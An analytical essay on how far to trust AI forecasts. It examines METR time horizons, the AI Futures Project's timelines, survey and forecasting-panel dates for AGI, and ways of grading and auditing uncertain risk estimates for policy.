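The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has relied heavily on time horizons. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. Its later model forecasts when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

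In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) use horizons to set the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) that an automated coder needs. Somebody first has to decide what horizon an automated coder would have. The model then estimates how much effective compute that horizon requires and when a company will have it, allowing for AI that speeds up research.

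The required horizon is a judgment with little evidence behind it. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced his from three years to one, and his median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reduction removes 1.6 doublings, or about five months at 89 days per doubling and ten months at 196. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Eli Lifland's median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. The two use the same model, but their medians differ by two years. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland guesses that part of the gap is "a pure vibes-level difference". Progress in coding agents makes Kokotajlo feel that an automated coder will arrive in 2027 or perhaps 2028, while Lifland's intuition is that it will take longer.

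By August, Lifland and his co-authors were calling the weaknesses of the horizon method huge. They did not know which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. They assume that the amount above 1 doubles at regular intervals, so an uplift of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, then 5, until it reaches the level they expect of an automated coder.

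Their largest revision came in November, after METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows down. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

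Several methods give similar dates. A simple extrapolation of "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extrapolating from staff members' reports of uplift gives mid-2028, and using Anthropic's figures for the share of its research done by AI gives late 2027. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027.

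The 1992 corroboration rule would raise the grade for this agreement, but the methods are far from independent. Most of them extrapolate the same recent acceleration, which METR measured at a single company. Readers also can't check the key step, the reasoning behind the 80%. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out that Anthropic redacted most of it, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR did rule out faster growth in training compute, so the disagreement is about the other inputs.

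### The dispute over the curve

The pseudonymous critic titotal had already criticized the original *AI 2027* forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in June 2025. The critique mainly targeted the superexponential curve, on which each doubling of the time horizon takes about 10% less time than the one before.

Suppose the next doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. A model that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a working year after about 34 months, and one that starts at 15 seconds gets there after about 39. With a constant 4.5-month doubling time, the same two models would take 58 and 85 months. So the measurement that supposedly anchors the forecast has little influence on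 it, and the date depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

Kokotajlo and Lifland chose this shape because people who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a twelve-month one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. An AI system that could handle tasks of any length would also have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. In their reply, they agreed that titotal had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and paid a $500 bounty. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. The strong disagreement about whether the trend is superexponential remained after the reply, and they included it in their own August 2026 list of weaknesses.

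The assumption that the trend in horizons continues can be scored with the Dutch matrix for assumptions, on which 2 is the best score.

| Criterion | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Situational limitations | 1 | Forecasters used METR's series partly because few other measures go back to 2019 |
| Plausibility | 1–2 | The growth has held for years, but nobody knows what keeps it going |
| Choice space | 0 | Three periods, two shapes of curve, and a slowdown are all available |
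| Agreement among peers | 1 | Several forecasters assume the same, and others expect slower growth |
| Agreement among stakeholders | 0–1 | A guess, because nobody has asked them |
| Sensitivity to the analyst's views | 0 | Colleagues with the same model differ by two years |
| Influence on results | 0 | It largely decides the date |

The first six average between 0.5 and 0.8 out of 2, and the seventh is 0, so the assumption is a weak link by the Dutch researchers' test. The dissent among peers includes *METR Time Horizons*, which says horizons have been growing about tenfold a year but will probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that developers have been rapidly increasing the compute they use for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, and that this rapid growth has to stop once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of total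 compute.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even if the trend continued, a forecaster would still have to infer the ability to do a job from task length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project has called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Many people who repost the chart also take it to mean that AI will soon replace office workers.

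METR warns against this reading. Most of its tasks are software tasks that a computer can mark automatically. Horizons in other fields follow similar trends from different starting points, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. In its research, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judged the whole result instead of running tests.

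Even within software, time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts a horizon of hours or days. A figure like "16 hours" is therefore meaningless without the set of tasks and the success rate, so both belong in the unit entry.

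OpenAI and Google have begun to publish their agents' results on employees' real tasks. The Russian news site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

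These rates imply a 50% horizon of less than about four hours, while the benchmark estimate at the time was 16 hours or more. Naam makes a similar comparison at 80% success. He puts the real horizon at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after adjusting OpenAI's data for flawed tasks and tool errors. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

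Part of this gap comes from the definition of task length. METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times as fast. Applying the full factor of ten would leave a three- or fourfold gap. The companies' data may also be biased in the other direction. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, and if those tasks were harder, the success rates understate progress.

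METR found the same weakness another way in its newest tests. It asked models to design AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Research depends on this kind of judgment, which time horizons based on automatically scored tasks mostly don't measure.

### Dates that people give

Respondents who are asked for a date skip these steps or do them in their heads. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer to another question, about when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply, was 2116. The answers are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

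The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel was asked about a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In spring 2026 the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047, both assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median probability that AGI will arrive by then, judged by whether most panellists would agree that it exists, was 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% chance implied by the experts' median date gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though combining medians this way calls for caution. The date by which the panel thinks AGI is more likely than not is therefore some years after the one that people quote.

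Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has two questions that define general AI differently. In July 2026, its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The later milestone requires some physical skill, such as assembling a model car.

| Source | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows down | 2027 |
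| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 2032 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Every non-physical occupation, if before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

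People often quote any of these figures as the date of AGI. Different definitions explain only part of the range, since Kokotajlo and Lifland give different dates for the same event. But nobody can tell how much the sources disagree until all of them give dates for the same event.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

METR's trend has done well over the one year for which it can be checked. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, a horizon of about 110 minutes. It reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the faster doubling time at four months. Mythos Preview came about a year after o3. Doubling every seven months would have given it a horizon of 6 hours, below the bottom of METR's interval. Doubling every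 four months would have given about 15 hours, close to METR's estimate of 16. The task suite changed in between, so the comparison is approximate. Still, anyone who had used the seven-month doubling time to be cautious would have forecast too short a horizon.

*AI 2027* has a more confusing record. In August 2025, a discussion started by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* compared it with GPT-5. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while one line on the forecasters' graph reached 4 hours by the end of that year. A commenter called this strong evidence against the superexponential model. Another noted that the best score on a coding benchmark was 75%, while the scenario predicted 85% by the end of the month. But according to Naam, Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 4 hours in early 2026, only a few months later than that line predicted.

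In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. That same month, Naam calculated that the scenario's task lengths were over 100 times too long for real work. Both comparisons can be right because they use different quantities, so supporters and critics can each cite a different output of the same forecast. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-authored the timeline forecast, had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the rest of the team expected.

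The group's later model then erred in the opposite direction. In August 2026, even its fastest version, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. If METR's estimate is right, this was a serious miss after less than three months. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

Elicited forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress, as the tournament's forecasts of near-term benchmark results did. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' date for machines that can do every task moved from 2060 to 2047, and their date for machines that can do every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. Nothing that happened in one year could justify moving a well-founded estimate by 48 years, so the 2164 estimate can't have been well founded.

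### Why the forecast gets a lower grade than the measurement

None of the milestones has arrived, so all these checks are indirect. A validation score doesn't depend on whether a figure passed its test, so a forecast that failed a test can score higher than an untested one. The test result belongs in the assessment entry.

The AI Futures date gets 1–2 for proxy because its inputs are benchmark scores and staff members' reports of their own productivity, which correlate with the ability to replace researchers, but perhaps only weakly. Empirical basis gets 1–2 because the inputs mix derived data with educated guesses, such as the 80%. Method gets 1 because the authors published quickly, call the analysis of their earlier error highly preliminary, and have changed their preferred approach twice in 2026. Validation gets 0–1 because the benchmark trend has been tested but the step from it to the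 milestone hasn't. Theoretical understanding gets 1.

The LEAP date scores 3 for proxy because the institute asked about the milestone directly but made the answer conditional. It scores 2 for method and 1 each for empirical basis, theoretical understanding and validation. It gets the 1 for validation because forecasters' shorter-range predictions about AI have been compared with results.

| Figure | Numeral | Unit | Spread | Assessment | Pedigree |
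|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Mythos Preview | ≥16 | Hours of skilled-human time, 50% success, METR's suite | 8.5 to 55 | [0.45–0.65], unreliable above 16 | {3, 2–3, 2–3, 1–2, 1–2} |
| AI Futures Project | 2027 | Year of the superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | February 2027 to mid-2028 across methods | [0.20–0.35], past errors in both directions | {1–2, 1–2, 1, 0–1, 1} |
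| LEAP experts | 2050 | Median year of AGI, if before 2100 | 40% by 2050, 40% from then to 2100, 20% later or never | [0.40], possibly too late | {3, 1, 2, 1, 1} |

Under the weak-link rule, a forecast built on METR's measurement gets the grade of the inference, 0.20–0.35, even though the measurement gets 0.45–0.65. Adding hundreds of long tasks to the suite would raise the measurement's grade but not the forecast's. Records like OpenAI's and Google's would help more, particularly if outsiders could check them and they covered the judgment-heavy parts of research.

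The LEAP date gets a better grade than the AI Futures date mostly because of its proxy score. Asking people about a milestone matches the milestone by construction, which is no reason to trust the resulting date more. As with the surveys and Carlsmith's estimate, the figure with less of its reasoning written out gets the better grade.

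## Whether a probability needs a grade, and what a low grade implies

Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and revise them by the rules of probability, have a short argument against grading a credence:

1. A credence already expresses its holder's uncertainty. Someone who says 5% has allowed for the weakness of her evidence.
2. In a single choice, the best option is the one with the highest expected value, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up.
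3. That calculation uses the probability and nothing about how anyone arrived at it.
4. A grade therefore can't change which option is best.

Suppose one urn holds 5 black balls and 95 white ones. Somebody filled a second urn with only black balls if a twenty-sided die came up 1, and with only white balls otherwise. The chance of drawing a black ball is 5% for either urn, so a bet on a single draw is worth the same, even though a gambler knows much more about what is in the first. A grade could even do harm if it led her to lower the second urn's 5% to 1% because she knows so little about it, since the 5% already accounts for her ignorance.

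The argument is right when someone makes a single decision using their own credence. But policy decisions are often different, because more evidence may arrive before the decision is final, and the decision-maker usually gets the number from someone else.

### Weight and resilience

The economist John Maynard Keynes noticed in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that new evidence may raise or lower a probability, but either way the probability then rests on more evidence. He called this amount the weight of the evidence, and admitted he wasn't sure how much it mattered.

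In the 1970s the philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a related idea, resilience, which is how little a probability changes when its holder learns more. He measured it as 1 minus the largest change that any discovery on a given list would cause. Suppose the gambler can see one ball drawn and put back. Her 5% for the first urn stays at 5%, so its resilience is 1. Her 5% for the second urn rises to 100% or falls to 0, a change of at most 95 points, so its resilience is 0.05. The philosopher James Joyce argued in 2005 that probabilities based on weightier evidence are typically more resilient.

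A Bayesian can accept all of this, because resilience is defined by credences the gambler already has. On this view, a grade is only a crude summary of those credences. That seems right, but people who publish a risk estimate rarely publish their other credences, so readers see only the 5%.

Instead of a grade, forecasters could publish a distribution over the probability, but Costanza and colleagues rejected this as hard to interpret. Their objection is weak for the urns, because "a 1 in 20 chance that the probability is 100%" is a claim about what an urn contains. It is stronger for AI catastrophe, unless the forecaster names the unknown fact that the probability depends on, such as how hard it is to align AI systems.

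Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, treats the probability of an AI catastrophe as uncertain in this way. His best estimate is 1.6%, and he thinks the true risk is more likely than not below 3%. He warns that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. For a single choice, though, the relevant number is the mean. If there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.5% and a 10% chance that it is 45.5%, the risk is probably below 1%, but the expected loss is the same as for a known 5% risk.

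Imprecise probability is a more radical alternative, in which a person holds a range of probabilities without picking one. Carlsmith's 1% to 40% could be read this way. The range reflects how thin the evidence is, but it often doesn't settle whether to act, because acting is favoured at one end and not at the other. Choosing the option with the best worst case settles it, but the decision then depends only on the most alarming probability in the range. A very wide range may also barely narrow as evidence comes in.

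### Two dams with the same 5%

A council owns two dams, and the failure of either would cost €100 million. Engineers put the chance of failure at 5% for both. The first dam has an old design, and 20 of 400 similar dams have failed. The second has a new design. The engineers think there is an 80% chance that the design is sound, which would make the risk 1%, and a 20% chance that it has a flaw, which would make the risk 21%. The weighted average is 5%.

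Strengthening a dam costs €6 million and removes the risk. Since the expected loss is €5 million, the council should leave both dams alone if it has to decide today.

Suppose a test can show whether the new design has the flaw. If it does, the council strengthens the dam for €6 million, and if not, it accepts an expected loss of €1 million. The average cost is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = €2 million, so the test is worth up to €3 million. For the old design, the council could collect records of 100 more dams. These would push the estimate above 6% only if more than 10 of the dams had failed, and about 5 failures are likely, so the records are worth almost nothing.

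Whether the test is worth buying also depends on the price of strengthening.

| Strengthening costs | Best choice without a test | Most the test is worth for the new dam |
|---|---|---|
| €0.5 million | Strengthen | Nothing |
| €3 million | Strengthen | €1.6 million |
| €6 million | Leave it | €3 million |
| €25 million | Leave it | Nothing |

In the first row, strengthening is worth it even if the dam is sound, and in the last row it isn't worth it even if the dam has the flaw. In the middle rows, the test result could change the decision. At €3 million it might keep the council from strengthening a sound dam, and at €6 million it might lead the council to strengthen a dangerous one.

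The same calculation applies to delay. If the test takes a year and keeping the new reservoir empty costs €1 million, waiting makes sense for the new dam but not for the old one. Waiting with a full reservoir would be riskier if dams with the flaw tend to fail in their first year, because the dam could fail before the test is finished.

A pedigree would grade the new dam's 5% as weak, which is a reason to look for a test. It would not supply the 1%, the 21% or the 80%, all of which the council needs to work out what the test is worth. Nor does a low grade show that a test exists. Someone could hold a poorly supported estimate of extinction risk for decades without finding any evidence that changed it.

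### Whose credence is it?

The first premise of the Bayesian argument is about the person who holds the credence. A minister who reads "5%" in a report already has her own opinion and has to decide how far to move it toward that figure. She should more or less adopt the 5% if it comes from counted failures, but move only part of the way if it comes from one person's hunch.

This matters even for a single choice with no prospect of new evidence, so I think it is the best reply to the Bayesian.

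A low grade for the 5% estimate means the minister should rely more on what she believed before, which may have been 0.5% or 20%. It gives her no reason to think the risk is below 5%.

### Stating confidence apart from likelihood

Petersen criticised the IPCC's 2001 use of "likely" for merging statistics with judgments about models. The IPCC's 2010 guidance gives authors a way to separate the two. They rate their confidence in a finding on a five-step scale from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far it agrees, and must not treat this rating as a probability. A separate scale covers likelihood, on which "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%.

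The IPCC's confidence and likelihood scales are not fully independent in practice. Authors should give a probability for an event only if they have high or very high confidence in it, and they then needn't state the confidence. Otherwise they normally state only their confidence. Under this rule, a panel on AI would not publish a probability of catastrophe, because none of the grades given to these figures reaches 0.5. Under NUSAP, the panel would keep the 5% and print the poor grade beside it. This gives readers more information, though they may remember only the number. The IPCC's approach avoids that problem, but readers can easily take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely".

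For food safety, Benford and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach. They prefer probability, partly because verbal scales are ambiguous and tend to hide value judgments. They want assessors to put as many uncertainties as they can into one quantitative statement, describe the rest in words beside it, and tell readers that the numbers are conditional on assumptions about the uncertainties left out. They consider ratings of evidence and agreement useful but not sufficient on their own.

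The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly conveys the strength of its evidence in prose, describing what researchers have observed, where evidence is thin and where experts disagree. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful measures, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people unprotected. Prose can explain a particular gap in the evidence better than a score can, but it makes the strength of evidence hard to compare across risks.

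### Are the probabilities too unreliable for policy?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using these probabilities. They don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise, and they largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. Their concern is legitimacy. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can't reject, and that a forecaster's estimate doesn't provide one.

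Induction and deduction are two of the ways to justify a probability. Induction needs a reference class, which is a set of similar past events, such as the accidents that car insurers use. The candidates for AI include animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but these provide little evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Deduction needs a reliable model. Astronomers have one for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Nobody has such a model for AI.

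That leaves subjective judgment, and judgments differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaints closely match low scores for empirical basis and theoretical understanding, so someone who accepts those scores should accept much of their diagnosis.

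A good track record would help with validation, but they argue that records can't show whether someone exaggerates rare risks. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. If they answer separate sets of questions, the more accurate forecaster needs about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With the Brier score, another common measure, the number is about a trillion. These totals are so large partly because luck on unrelated questions outweighs the difference in accuracy. If both answered the same questions, roughly a hundred thousand would be enough on either measure. No forecaster has a record that long, so the argument still holds.

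They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field, and the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to go high because its penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens is unlimited. They acknowledge that this leads a forecaster to report the mean of her range, and suggest that the median might be closer to what she believes. For an expected-value decision, however, the mean is the right number, so this part of the supposed inflation is not an error.

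One of the weaker replies to the essay, the Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), dismisses it as a misunderstanding of basic Bayesian epistemology. That objection doesn't answer the essay's argument about what governments owe to citizens who disagree.

Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus, gives a better defence of the numbers in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that phrases like "very unlikely" are too vague for a useful disagreement. In her example, a sceptic puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. The sceptic sees a 1% chance of a cyberattack, carried out with AI, that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise her estimate of existential risk to one in a thousand if it happened. The worried person sees an 80% chance of the attack, and would raise their estimate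 only to 10.2%.

The sceptic's figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, which is ten times her total. This supports Hickman's case, because nobody could have found the inconsistency if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely". But numbers can also be misread. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%.

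A reader who commented on the essay raised the most damaging objection, that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can know which way a policy would move it. They argue that concentrating powerful AI in a few companies creates single points of failure, but that argument would also get a low grade. Another commenter noted that a policy maker needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk, and that a single probability of doom leaves out what its author assumed people would do about it.

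### Acting on a badly founded number

People draw opposite conclusions from the same weak evidence. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts that have low confidence scores. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a 1% chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to call for urgent investigation and precautions.

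A low grade alone justifies neither dismissing the forecast nor taking precautions. A minister who dismisses the forecast and changes nothing is acting as if the risk were close to zero, and she has no better evidence for that. But the argument for precaution needs some support for the 1%, since anyone can attach 1% to an imagined disaster, and the precautions have to make things better. As with the dams, whether to act depends on what a measure costs, what it would achieve, and whether useful evidence could arrive in time.

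Cheap measures may be worthwhile at almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), list policies they expect to help however AI develops, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. People with much higher estimates of the risk can support many of these. Kapoor et al. (2025), in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, describe considerable agreement on near-term policy between two camps whose long-term forecasts differ widely.

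However, the 2025 essay also discusses policies, such as releasing models openly, that would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these cautiously and being ready to change course. This recommendation assumes that the dangerous case is fairly unlikely, so here they too rely on a probability, even if they don't write it down.

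A better grade would not settle the dispute. The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) argues for improving society's resilience instead of taking extraordinary measures. According to a summary by Downes, it objects that such measures restrict activity because of anticipated harms, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Better evidence would weaken only the first objection.

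Others want governments to prepare now so that they can act later. LawAI bases its case for this on several assumptions, including a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and deep uncertainty about its effects. Like keeping the reservoir empty during the test, these preparations are only useful if the evidence comes before the harm. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty makes delay tempting and that delay also has risks.

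### Scoring down the other side's numbers

People can misuse a grade to discredit or defend a number. In *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) recount how tobacco companies exaggerated uncertainty about the health effects of smoking to suit themselves, and how a former US official accused industry of doing the same to hold off a stricter limit on workers' exposure to beryllium, a toxic metal. Parties can also play uncertainty down. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that relied on data from a short period of rising house prices, which made it look very unlikely that many borrowers would default together.

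A motivated scorer can bias a pedigree in several ways. She can choose which use to grade a number for. The 2023 survey scored 0.15–0.30 as an estimate of the risk but 0.65 as a measure of opinion. She can also choose the panel, and because the lowest score sets the green area of a kite diagram, one hostile expert can remove most of it. The easiest way is to grade only the numbers she dislikes. A company that opposes regulation could commission a pedigree for "10%" and leave its own claim that the risk is negligible ungraded, even though that claim is also an estimate and would be an educated guess with little or no validation.

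The organisers of a grading can make biased scoring harder by deciding in advance how the estimate will be used and which matrix to use, recruiting scorers from both sides, and applying the same criteria to high and low estimates. If scorers give written reasons, an outsider can also check whether they treated similar evidence differently. Even with these measures, a party can still quote only the lowest score.

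A legal duty to grade risk estimates could itself be used to obstruct regulation. In 2006 the US government proposed a bulletin setting standards for agencies' risk assessments, and critics saw it as an attempt to slow regulation down in the name of transparency. If a regulator needed a full pedigree before making any rule about AI, its opponents could contest every score. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2015) quotes Daniel Sarewitz, a scholar of science policy, who argues that in such contests the experts on each side cancel each other out and the stronger political or economic interests win, as they would have without the science.

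### Sensitivity auditing

Saltelli and his co-authors propose sensitivity auditing, a broader check for models that influence policy. An auditor runs an ordinary sensitivity analysis and also examines who built the model, for what purpose, and what they took for granted. The table applies their seven rules to the AI estimates.

| Rule | An example from the AI estimates |
|---|---|
| Watch for models used as rhetoric | Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model, but their dates differ by two years because of their intuitions |
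| Hunt for assumptions | The trend in time horizons will continue |
| Check whether anyone has played down uncertainty in the inputs | The simulated experts in the cyber model gave ranges that were too narrow, though nobody intended it |
| Find the sensitive assumptions before critics do | An outside critic showed how much the *AI 2027* dates depended on the shape of the curve |
| Aim for transparency | Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind METR's figure of 80% |
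| Do the right sums | A minister asks about extinction and gets a figure for disempowerment |
| Vary all the assumptions together | Carlsmith tried low and high values across his premises and got 1% to 40% |

An auditor can use a pedigree matrix to look for assumptions. Dutch researchers did this with an estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. They found 35 assumptions, the most important being that power lines cause leukaemia at all. The assumptions with the largest expected effect also had the lowest pedigree scores, and the most problematic ones were hidden in figures that the modellers had taken from epidemiologists.

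A calculation that varies inputs only within their stated ranges can miss errors of this kind. The safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models, and its builders assumed that water seeped through the rock at between 0.02 and 1 millimetre a year. Researchers then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year, far outside the assumed range.

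Saltelli and colleagues cite a test by the economist Edward Leamer for whether a result is good enough. The range of assumptions has to be wide enough to be credible, and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. Unlike a grade, this test takes the decision into account. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% passes if the decision is about a measure worth taking at any risk above 0.5%, but fails if the measure is worth taking only above 10%.

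An audit produces no standard score, so no one can quote a low score out of context, but readers can't quickly compare two estimates. An audit also needs a model to examine. A survey respondent who answers 5% gives an auditor no assumptions to vary, but a scorer can still ask what the 5% is based on.
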